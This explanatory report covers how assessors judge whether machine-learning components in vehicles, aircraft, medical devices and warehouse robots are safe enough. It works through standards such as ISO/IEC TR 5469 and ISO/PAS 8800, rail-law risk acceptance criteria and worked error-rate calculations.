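# Assessing whether an AI component is safe enough when no established assessment method exists

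## What has to be settled before an AI component can be judged safe

Safety assessment means deciding whether the risk from a vehicle, aircraft, machine or medical device is low enough to accept. Assessors can follow an established method for most parts of such a product. But some products now contain learned components. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the processing before and after it. There is often no accepted method for assessing these components, so the assessor has to work out what "safe enough" means and how to show it before judging the component.

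A mobile robot carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A forklift driver there drives on when someone on foot stops, catches his eye and waves him through. To work at a similar pace, the robot needs a component that recognises from camera images whether a person has noticed it and is giving way. Suppose the developers report 98% accuracy on 1,000 test images, of which 900 show people giving way and 100 show people who are not. The component got 20 images wrong, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which ones. If all 20 are among the 900, the robot waits 20 times unnecessarily and hurts nobody. If all 20 are among the 100, the component wrongly judges that one in five of those people are giving way, and the robot drives towards them.

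Even with a better metric, such as the share of false "giving way" signals, the assessor would need to know how often the robot meets people, how fast it travels, whether a separate laser scanner stops it before contact, and whether the test images resemble this warehouse. He would also need to know how often a robot may drive at a person before the risk is too high, which no test can determine.

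### Hazard, risk and safety

The usual vocabulary comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their guide for people who draft safety standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as the moving robot, which could break someone's leg. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the aisle, it depends on how often someone walks in front of the robot, how often the robot wrongly drives on, and whether the person can step aside. The learned component mainly affects the second of these factors.

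Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, and warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. No product is, because some residual risk remains after every protective measure. How much of it people will tolerate depends on the context and on society's current values. According to a note in Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary for electrical energy storage, the intolerable level needs to be defined case by case. The risk acceptance criterion is the rule for setting that level. The safety target is the highest probability or rate of a harmful event that the rule allows.

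Engineers derive safety goals from the hazards. These goals are the top-level requirements that must hold if the risk is to be acceptable. Car makers derive them in a hazard analysis. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a tool vendor's glossary of the main automotive safety standard, describes how analysts pair each hazard with an operational situation and rate the pair by severity, exposure and controllability. This analysis produces the safety goals, each with an integrity level that sets how rigorously developers must build the function. For the robot, one safety goal might be that it must not drive towards a person who has not given way.

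Integrity levels differ by industry. In an overview of its general functional safety standard, IEC (2022) describes the four safety integrity levels (SIL) as ranges of risk reduction, from a factor of 10 to 100 at SIL 1 up to a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4. If a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years, a SIL 1 function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 would reduce that to one death about every 800 years. The level applies to a whole safety function, such as opening a valve within two seconds when a vessel reaches a set pressure, so it covers the sensor, logic and valve together.

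### Safety belongs to the system in its use

An AI component is not safe or unsafe by itself; an assessor can only judge it against what the system requires of it. Suppose the same component is used in two robots, one that moves at walking pace and has a scanner that stops it in front of any obstacle, and another that moves at forklift speed and has no scanner. The component makes the same mistakes in both, but the risk is very different. *AMLAS*, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning, starts from the same point. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which extends AMLAS, states that such arguments are meaningful only when they rest on the wider system and its operational context. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adds that reliable components are not enough for safety, and favours methods that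 also examine system-wide failures and emergent behaviour.

ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design first among the ways of reducing risk, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users. A slower robot or a separate walkway may therefore do more to protect people in the aisle than another month of training the AI component, and it will still work when the camera is dirty. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that perception built with machine learning will never be perfect and that system designers have to plan for its errors.

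### How assessors judge conventional software

Software fails because somebody made a mistake, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. Engineers call such failures systematic, as opposed to random hardware failures, such as a valve wearing out, which they can count. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, a vendor's guide to the aviation software standard, notes that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. Aviation instead requires developers to follow processes that find and remove them. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), by a group made up largely of engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, explains that the required rigour rises with the severity of what could go wrong, from level E to level A.

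Under such a process, developers write a complete specification and refine it step by step into detailed requirements and then code. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and trace the code back to the requirements, to find missing functions and unexplained code. Reviewers read the documents and the code. Testers measure structural coverage, the share of the program that their tests exercise. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. The stricter modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that several of the more demanding safety standards use both.

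Specification is emphasised because mistakes in it cause many failures. IEC cite a study of 34 incidents involving control systems in which specification was the primary cause in 44% of cases, more than any later phase. The approach works because the developers' intent is written in a form that people can read. If the program misbehaves, the text contains a fault that a careful reader has a chance of finding.

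### Why these methods do not carry over

The specification has to be settled, but everyday concepts are hard to define precisely. In trying to specify a pedestrian detector, Delseny and colleagues find that a dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" doesn't help, because the dictionary defines "person" in terms of "human", and further definitions never reach anything a camera measures. Delseny and colleagues concede that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness. It matters more for learned components because they are most useful where the gap between the concept in the requirement and the sensor data is widest. "Giving way" is even harder to specify, because a worker who stops to read his phone looks much like one who stops for the robot.

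In practice, according to the National Academies, the training data serves as the component's specification, but it is incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety between the training examples depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two examples should get a response between their labels. Training can also add behaviour that nobody asked for. Delseny and colleagues conclude that a dataset must meet the usual engineering requirements for a specification, such as correctness, completeness and consistency, and must also represent the real environment.

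*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, explains that traceability breaks down because the training process and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) take the place of source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. There is no low-level design to trace. The paper also cites non-determinism, because some models return different outputs for the same input. That is true of models that sample their output, as chatbots do, but a frozen image classifier gives the same answer to the same image every time, apart from small numerical effects. The robot's engineers can reproduce an error as often as they like, but they won't find a line of code that causes it, because no weight corresponds to a requirement.

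A reviewer can check the program that multiplies a neural network's inputs by its weights, and ordinary tests for overflow or rounding faults apply to it. But the same program with other weights might do a different task, such as reading traffic signs, and the reviewer cannot tell what the network will do by reading the weights. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by two German occupational safety specialists, argues that a deep-learning system is hard to evaluate fully because it is too complex for anyone to describe in full. Neural networks are the hardest AI components to review. Engineers can write out a decision tree from root to leaf and, as Delseny and colleagues point out, turn it into a complete set of low-level requirements. An assessor may therefore reasonably ask whether the task needs a neural network.

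*Structural coverage.* A network runs the same instructions for nearly every input, so almost any single image yields full code coverage. For MC/DC, the result depends on the activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its input. According to *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), one test case is enough for the arctangent, because the code then contains no branch. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, every neuron contains an if-then-else. The paper calls MC/DC intractable for such networks, which strictly speaking is an overstatement, on the grounds that the possible combinations grow exponentially and 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 of them, about 10^90.

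Each ReLU has only one condition, so MC/DC taken literally requires testers to observe every neuron both on and off. The explosion concerns combinations of branches. The literal requirement helps little because it is close to neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* points out that a few training images can bring neuron coverage to 100%.

The same paper proposes four stricter criteria modelled on MC/DC. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) doubts that any refinement of coverage criteria will help. It cites preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between the coverage metrics of the time and a network's performance or robustness to attack. Its deeper objection is that high coverage means only that the tests exercised features the network had learned in training. If no one in the training images wears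 a hooded raincoat, a test set that also lacks hooded raincoats can still reach full coverage.

Assessors of conventional software do not need an error rate, because they treat the design errors that remain after a rigorous process as rare enough to accept. A learned component keeps making errors even after a flawless process, because its sensors miss things and its method is statistical. Delseny and colleagues also found that existing development standards do not consider data collection, labelling or model training, so the standards offer little help in making the process rigorous. The assessor of a learned component therefore needs to know its error rate.

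*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* objects to this kind of measurement on the grounds that software failures are systematic, and that counting them as if they were random is infeasible and does not uncover the design problems behind them. The objection is half right for a learned component, whose errors are systematic but are triggered by inputs that occur with some frequency in use. Testers can therefore estimate its error rate relative to an operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input. The estimate holds only for that profile and does not explain what causes the errors, so assessors still have to examine the data and the design.

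Mathematical proof can help in narrow cases. Delseny and colleagues describe a method called Reluplex, which researchers used to prove properties of a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft, for instance that it gives no strong alert when the other aircraft is vertically distant. Such a property can be stated in terms of a few measured quantities, whereas nobody knows how to write "this person is giving way" as a formula over pixels.

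The same group also looked for precedents among systems that authorities already certify. Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, are also statistical, but they have few inputs and well-understood noise. A dedicated standard prescribes their tests, and certifying learned functions the same way would require a separate standard for each one. Complex processors are nearly as opaque as neural networks, but engineers trust them partly because they have been widely used for a long time, a record that a component trained for one warehouse task lacks.

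### Two questions, and the order in which to answer them

The assessor of a learned component must decide what would count as safe enough and what would prove it, and must then find out whether the component passes. An established standard settles the first task in advance, which makes it easy to overlook that the two are separate. Guidance written for AI does not always settle it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that the automotive document ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's risk criterion down into error rates for the component, and argues that this has not been done for conditionally automated cars.

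Testing cannot determine how safe a component must be. According to ISO/IEC, tolerable risk depends on factors including society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost-effectiveness. They also call for reviewing the tolerable level of risk when technology improves.

Teams are nevertheless tempted to start with the component. Suppose the robot's developers train a model, see that it reaches 98% accuracy, and then write "at least 98% accuracy" into the requirements. Passing is no evidence of safety, because the requirement was set to match the model's result. Had the model reached only 95%, they would have required 95%, even though the robot would be working around the same people in the same aisle. Nobody has asked which errors are dangerous either. A team can also set the requirement too high, demanding 99.9% from a component whose errors a scanner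 already catches and spending money that would have improved safety more elsewhere.

The National Academies describe how designers plot accuracy against the amount of training data and use this learning curve to set an accuracy target. In doing so, the designers weigh the cost of data against the error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. This is sound engineering if someone then checks that the rest of the system can handle the remaining errors. The curve shows what accuracy a project can afford. If that is lower than the safety goal requires, and no change to the system makes up the difference, the component should not be used for that task.

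It helps to write the criteria down before anyone sees the results, and to give the checking to people who did not build the model. The National Academies recommend a separate verification team with its own data requirements. The assessor's steps, with a return to an earlier one whenever a later one fails, are these:

1. Describe the system, its users, its operating conditions and its foreseeable misuse.
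2. Identify the hazards and derive the safety goals.
3. Choose the risk acceptance criterion and set the safety target for the system.
4. Decide which errors of the component can contribute to a hazard.
5. Turn the system's target into a requirement on the component.
6. Fix the evidence that will count, including the test data and how sure the result must be.
7. Test the component, and add runtime checks and limits on use where they are needed.
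8. Set out the argument with its evidence and assumptions, have independent reviewers attack it, and keep checking it in operation.

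## What current standards and regulators provide, and where they stop

Before taking these steps, assessors should find out whether a committee or regulator has already done some of them. They should start with the standard for the whole product, such as ISO 26262 for a car's electronics, and then look for any document that extends it to AI. For each document, they need to know whether it covers their kind of component, how low the risk or error rate must be, and what evidence is acceptable. If a document describes the evidence but gives no limit for the risk or error rate, assessors still have to set one themselves.

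The assessor should also check the document's type and stage. A technical report only gives information. A technical specification or a publicly available specification (PAS) can contain requirements, but it needs less agreement than a full international standard. A developer may cite a draft as though it were in force, so the assessor can check the project's stage code in ISO's catalogue. Code 30.60 means the comment period on a draft has closed, 60.60 means ISO has published the document, and 90.92 means a committee will revise it.

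### ISO/IEC TR 5469, the general guidance

The document with the widest scope is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), which applies to any industry. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). TR 5469 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective functions, such as an emergency stop, working correctly. As a technical report, it contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it, so an assessor should first check whether their sector's standard forbids AI.

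TR 5469 covers AI inside a protective function, conventional functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design protective functions. It has no method for informing users or for making the design itself safer, for example by slowing a warehouse robot down or building a separate walkway.

It sorts AI along two axes. The usage level describes what the AI does in the system. The levels are listed here with invented examples from a warehouse:

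| Level | Where the AI is used | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can lead to automated decisions | A network whose output stops the robot |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that tells maintenance staff a camera is dirty |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that tunes the stopping rule |
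| B2 | Only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that affects how often the robot meets people |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect on it | A pallet counter on its own computer |

The technology class describes how far existing standards cover the AI. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, no known methods achieve it.

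One component can contain parts of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A learned model can also be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training, which is a reason to use simple models where they can do the task.

The assessor's options depend on the combination of level and class. Existing standards can be used for Class I at every level, and their risk reduction concepts can be used for any class at level D. For Class II at levels A1 to C, the assessor must assemble an "appropriate set of requirements" from those concepts and from the literature that TR 5469 surveys. For Class III at those levels, TR 5469 provides nothing the assessor can use. Only level D allows a component to keep learning in operation, because the other levels assume that training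 ends before use.

### Classifying two components

One of the two worked examples in TR 5469 is a mobile platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Its cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to every point in the image. Conventional software turns this depth image into a 3D view, checks it for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. The network is at level A1 because its output can stop the robot without anyone intervening. It is Class II because the example's analysis is meant to identify available methods for each property the network needs, such as robustness to disturbed images. The other example, a network that recognises pedestrians in a car's camera images, gets the same classification for the same reasons.

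The component that judges whether a person is giving way is harder to classify. If the robot has no scanner, only the component's judgement keeps the robot from driving at someone, so the component is level A1. If an independent scanner can stop the robot in time, the component is outside the safety function. Its errors still make the scanner intervene more often, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as an example of level C.

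The class depends on whether the developers can define a correct output. For the depth network they can, because they can measure the distance to a person with a tape measure. For "giving way" they may not be able to, which would leave them no basis for choosing test methods. The component would then be Class III, for which TR 5469 identifies no suitable methods at level A1 or level C.

The designers could give the component a narrower task that they can define and measure, such as detecting whether a person is standing still outside the robot's path. Or they could design the scanner to cope even if the component is wrong at every encounter, and separate the two enough that the component no longer affects the safety function. This second option would be a case for level D.

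Class II rests on judgement, which is a weakness of the scheme. In both worked examples, the network is Class II because methods exist for its properties, but neither example shows that these methods reduce the risk enough. Two competent assessors could disagree about a network's class, and the developer has a strong interest in avoiding Class III.

### From desirable properties to acceptance criteria

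For a Class II component, TR 5469 offers a procedure called the three-stage realization principle. It divides an AI system into data acquisition, knowledge induction (which includes training), and the processing that generates outputs. At each stage, developers choose desirable properties, break each property into topics, find methods that address each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods.

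Verifiability is one of the properties that TR 5469 lists for the warehouse robot's depth network. At the output stage, it includes how to assess the network's performance. The developers have to define what counts as a correct output and which range of inputs they will evaluate. They can then measure performance on single pixels, images, sequences of images or the whole dataset. A criterion might be that the estimated distance is within 10 cm of the true distance for 99% of pixels.

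Those figures are invented, because TR 5469 gives none. The choice of measure matters as much as the figure. A person ten metres away can fill less than 1% of a wide-angle image, so a network could meet this criterion and still miss the person. Requiring the network to detect every person soon enough for the robot to stop would be closer to the safety goal.

Some of the criteria in the examples are more concrete. For the car's camera, two people independently label each image and a third labels a random 10% again. This shows whether the labels are consistent, but not how often the trained network fails. Other criteria only require a document, such as a test plan or a stopping rule fixed in advance, so a team could meet them with a plan that is too weak.

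Finally, the developers combine the criteria in an overall acceptance argument, which has to show that these criteria fit a general risk acceptance criterion. TR 5469 lists ALARP and three other possible general criteria but does not choose between them. Neither worked example includes this step, which would connect the share of correct pixels to the number of people the robot may injure.

### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

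ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 contains requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees is writing the specification.

As far as public records show, no part of the series has been published. Part 1 was registered in May 2024, according to its project entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the catalogue entries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* and IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. A press release from the testing company TÜV SÜD about its AI testing also describes the series as still in development. An assessor can take ideas from the drafts but can't accept a claim of conformity with them.

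Part 1 will matter most because it sets requirements, which a product can pass or fail. Its project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, and states that users should apply the document together with the relevant functional safety standards. DIN describes part 2 in the same terms, but as guidance. Neither description mentions acceptable error rates, so assessors will probably still need to take the safety target from elsewhere.

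### Road vehicles

Cars have the most detailed guidance. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a network's weights. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where the system works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as when a fault-free network fails to detect a pedestrian in a dark raincoat. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts and extends both standards for a vehicle's AI components.

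The standards that apply depend on the function. In *Road vehicles*, for example, an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because it does not have to perceive the car's surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a component that estimates a battery's remaining charge, combines ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 and notes that ISO 21448 must be added for complex sensors such as cameras. The engineers break down the vehicle's safety requirements under ISO 26262 and allocate some to the AI system. If the AI cannot meet its share, they may have to revise the wider safety concept.

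*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers derive requirements for the AI itself under ISO/PAS 8800. They start from the functional requirements, the allocated safety requirements and a definition of the possible inputs. They then add the safety properties the AI should have, the results of safety analyses, and any insufficiencies found in operation. The paper's worked example is a module that detects whether an automated car is still inside the area where it may drive.

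ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. For automated driving, these include ISO/TS 5083. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as a safety framework aimed particularly at levels 3 and 4, where the system drives under stated conditions.

ISO/PAS 8800 also does not specify how low the residual risk must be. ISO explains that applications and their safety requirements vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, to set detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low level. The document has clauses on quantitative targets and on designing thresholds, but each project has to justify its own choices in an assurance argument.

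That is reasonable for a document that covers both engine controllers and pedestrian detectors. It also means two carmakers could follow the document and accept very different error rates for the same task.

The document is also general about technology, since its published scope concentrates on machine learning but does not cover the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. ISO moved it to stage 90.92 in February 2026, so a revision is coming. The current edition remains usable, but assessors should record which edition they applied.

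ISO/PAS 8800 fits large language models poorly. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined models that control a vehicle based on the driver's spoken commands. They found that the standard has only a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour that matches human values and the intent people expect of the system.

The paper also notes that carmakers usually obtain such a model from an AI lab and have little control over its data or training, so they cannot carry out measures that depend on managing the data from the start. ISO/PAS 8800 includes reward modelling, which trains a model towards preferred behaviour, but mostly only the lab can use it. Another of its measures, specifying the desired values, can be as simple as instructing the model in plain text, but this remains untested in safety-critical use until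 someone tries it in the particular vehicle. The paper's own test covered one open-source system with 30 spoken commands per model, which is enough to show that the gaps can matter but too little to estimate how often failures would occur.

China has approved a national standard, effective 1 July 2027, for cars with level 3 and 4 automation, according to the Russian car site Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*. It requires the system to be as safe as an attentive and skilled driver, and outside certification bodies will check this on test tracks, on roads and in simulation. The requirement applies to the whole vehicle, so an assessor would still have to work out what it implies for a single component such as a camera network. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November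 2026 that ISO has published a standard on showing that virtual test results are trustworthy. It helps an assessor decide whether to believe a simulated result, but not whether the result is good enough.

According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report by the Chinese broadcaster CRI, China's standards authority has approved the start of an international standard on AI safety in cars. Experts from China and the United States jointly lead the project, which was announced in September 2026 and includes participants from Germany, France, Japan and other countries. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that its main aim is to establish quantitative indicators, along with risk controls from the first safety analysis to monitoring on the road. He also said that a figure for the whole vehicle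 would have to be divided among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. Such indicators would fill the gap that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves, but assessors have none to apply yet.

### Aviation, medical devices and nuclear plants

Aviation already has probability limits for system failures, graded by severity, but no established way to show that a learned component meets its share of them. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers applications that assist a human and those in which human and AI work as a team. It leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA proposes replacing the trace from requirements to code with "learning assurance", a set of objectives for managing the data, the training and the checks on the trained model. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications based on this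 approach in its notice of proposed amendment 2025-07.

The aviation industry is writing its own process standard. The survey *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists AS6983, which covers developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain AI, and EUROCAE's working group WG-114, which works with SAE's committee G-34. Until the groups publish a standard and the authority accepts it as a means of compliance, an applicant has to agree on a method with the authority for each project. The assessor should ask for that agreement in writing before looking at any results.

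ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not prescribe a level. ISO/TS 24971-2, still a draft in 2025, is meant to explain how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. This kind of guidance can help manufacturers find hazards they would otherwise miss, such as training images that come from only one hospital's scanner. Manufacturers still have to decide how many missed tumours are acceptable given the device's benefits, and justify that decision.

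The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation holds that its existing framework, which sets goals without prescribing a technology, also covers AI. The operator has to justify the design in a safety case. In September 2024 the office published a joint paper on AI with the Canadian and US nuclear regulators. The three regulators advise developers to consider how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed. This advice helps an operator decide where AI is suitable, but it does not include an accepted error rate or test procedure for a learned component.

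### Machinery

The warehouse robot counts as machinery, so in Europe it falls under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. The Regulation requires an independent conformity assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An assessor has to establish early whether a network frozen after training fits that wording, because this can determine whether the manufacturer may assess its own product.

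The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The assessor should check the amended text to see which date applies to the machine and how the Act's duties relate to the Machinery Regulation.

These laws require evidence but do not provide a method for producing it. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery*, part 5, relates machine learning in machines to ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. But TÜV SÜD states that few established procedures still exist for turning AI test results into evidence for a conformity assessment.

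The company has a commercial interest in the problem, since it announced this together with a partnership to solve it. Its partner, QuantPi, tests AI systems without access to their parameters or training data and reports the results with statistical confidence limits. TÜV SÜD, as a body authorised to assess machinery, recognises this evidence. For the warehouse robot, such a test could support the claim, at a stated confidence level, that the component wrongly reports "giving way" in at most one of 1,000 cases, but someone would still have to decide whether that rate is low enough.

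### What is settled in each sector

| Sector | What is settled | What is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry | TR 5469 provides classes, usage levels and a procedure for deriving acceptance criteria. Its successor, TS 22440, was still in draft in 2026. | The choice of risk acceptance criterion, all thresholds, and whether the chosen methods reduce the risk enough |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover malfunctions and insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI. Its revision is pending. | Error rates for the component, and evidence for language models bought from outside. The project on quantitative indicators has only started. |
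| Aviation | Failure limits exist for systems, and EASA has published objectives for learning assurance. EASA proposed detailed specifications in 2025. | An accepted means of compliance for the learned component, which applicants agree with the authority |
| Medical devices | ISO 14971 prescribes the risk management process. Its machine-learning guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, was in draft in 2025. | The acceptable level of risk and the performance the model needs |
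| Nuclear (UK) | The existing goal-setting framework applies, and the operator must provide a safety case. | The method of justification and any error rate for the component |
| Machinery (EU) | The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. The AI Act's high-risk duties follow in December 2027 and August 2028. | Whether a frozen network counts as "self-evolving", which duties apply, and the safety target for the component |

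## Criteria that set a limit on acceptable risk

When no standard provides a safety target, someone has to derive one from a risk acceptance criterion. European rail law has an explicit procedure for this, and assessors in other industries can use the same reasoning.

### Three routes in European rail law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) gives a company that proposes a significant change to a railway three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. The company can follow a code of practice (written rules that control the hazard when applied correctly). It can compare the new system with a reference system that has proven acceptably safe in use. Or it can estimate the risk explicitly and compare the result with a criterion. The company may choose a different method for each hazard. The independent assessment body may not impose one, but it checks how the company applied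 its choice.

A code of practice saves the most work because the company doesn't have to analyse the risk further. The code must be relevant to the hazard and either widely recognised in the railway domain or justified to the satisfaction of the assessment body. A company will struggle to find such a code for a neural network that detects people on the track from camera images, because guidance such as TR 5469 doesn't set the thresholds. This only affects hazards to which the network contributes, and the train's brakes and doors can still follow their own codes.

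A reference system must still qualify for approval today, have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. An older obstacle detector might meet these conditions. A human driver watching the track is a doubtful reference because a driver and a camera network have very different interfaces. Where the new system deviates from the reference, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe. Without a code of practice or a second reference system, it can only do so by estimating the risk.

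Explicit estimation is therefore the only method that is always available. For technical failures, the regulation sets numerical limits. If a failure could directly cause an accident with many deaths, it may occur at most once per billion operating hours (10^-9 per hour). If it could directly kill a very small number of people, the limit is once per ten million hours (10^-7). The company may use a weaker target if the failure does not lead directly to the accident and other barriers provide the same level of safety. These targets took years to agree, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015), which added them, explains that checking whether they would maintain existing safety took much longer than expected.

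A learned component can't qualify on its failure rate alone. The company must also control systematic failures, which include nearly all of a trained network's errors, by following processes defined in acknowledged standards. Without an acknowledged standard for training, the company has to justify its training process as well as the failure rate.

The method deals with changes to something that already exists, and van Veen (2014) points out in *Is it safe enough?* that it also assumes the current situation is safe.

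### Minimum endogenous mortality

An explicit risk estimate is useful only if there is a limit to compare it with. The rail standard EN 50126 describes several criteria for setting that limit. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2015), a draft of the standard's second part, places them in an informative annex, so they are guidance rather than requirements. The car industry uses much the same criteria. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that ISO 21448 lists them as possible grounds for accepting a risk, and that each needs a benchmark.

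Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) requires that a new technical system not significantly increase the death rate at about age ten, when people are least likely to die. EN 50126 limits the increase to one twentieth of that rate, because people normally use or encounter several technical systems. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, use recent German mortality figures to calculate a limit of about 2.5 deaths per million people per year, which implies a reference mortality of about 50 per million.

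EN 50126 uses death rates from the 1980s. Junietz and colleagues suggest that the reference death rate has since fallen to about a quarter of its earlier value, which implies an older limit of about 10 deaths per million people per year. An assessor should check which mortality table a MEM calculation uses.

To turn the yearly limit into an hourly one, divide it by the hours of exposure:

hourly limit = yearly limit ÷ hours of exposure per year

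Suppose a warehouse worker spends 500 hours a year near the robots. The limit is then 2.5 per million divided by 500, or 5 deaths per billion hours of exposure. For a visitor who spends 10 hours a year there, the limit would be 250 deaths per billion hours. The robots cannot behave differently for each person, so the limit has to be set for the most exposed person.

These rates apply to a person, but the designers need a rate for the robot. Suppose 20 robots each run 4,000 hours a year among 50 equally exposed workers. The workers' combined limit is 125 deaths per million years. The robots run 80,000 hours a year in total, so the limit is 1.6 deaths per billion robot-hours. If 500 workers shared the same robots, the limit would rise to 16, because MEM limits the risk to each person and not the total number of deaths. A site with many exposed workers therefore needs a separate limit on total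 deaths.

Critics can fairly object that one twentieth is an arbitrary share, and that a ten-year-old's chance of dying has little to do with pallets. The best defence is that other evidence leads to similar figures. Junietz and colleagues cite studies, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, that put the risk people accept at about 10 deaths per million people per year for work, and about 1 per million for involuntary risks such as dying as a passenger in a train crash. The MEM limit lies between the two, and this rough agreement makes it look less arbitrary.

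MEM doesn't need a comparable product, so it can be applied to a system that does something entirely new. However, it can lead to target rates so low that a developer may be unable to show that a learned component meets them.

### At least as good as the existing system

French rail law instead uses existing systems as the benchmark. Its rule is called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "globally at least equivalent" (GALE) in English. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as requiring a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. "Globally" means overall, so the new system may be worse on one hazard if it makes up for this on others. The German rule *mindestens gleiche Sicherheit* (at least the same safety) applies a similar idea to single deviations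 from accepted practice, according to the blog post *Different types of risk analysis* (2018).

Junietz and colleagues apply GAMAB to an automated driving system on German motorways. They assume that a user travels 4,000 km a year at 100 km/h, which takes 40 hours. Their figures imply that a driver on those roads currently faces a risk of about 1.5 deaths per billion kilometres, or 150 per billion hours. Under GAMAB, the automated system may not exceed this rate.

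For the user of the system, they propose a looser limit, the existing risk plus the MEM allowance:

6.1 + 2.5 = 8.6 deaths per million users per year

The formula allows a new system to be about 40% more dangerous for its user than driving is today. The reasoning is that users benefit from the technology and choose to switch it on. A regulator who has promised the public safer roads might find this limit hard to defend.

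GAMAB needs reliable accident data, which few sites have. Suppose a company has run 100 scanner-guided vehicles for ten years, each for 4,000 hours a year, and recorded two injuries. The rate is 0.5 injuries per million hours, but with so few injuries the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.8. The developer will prefer the upper end as the target, while a cautious assessor will prefer the lower end, which is 30 times stricter. They should agree on how to treat this uncertainty before anyone tests the new robot.

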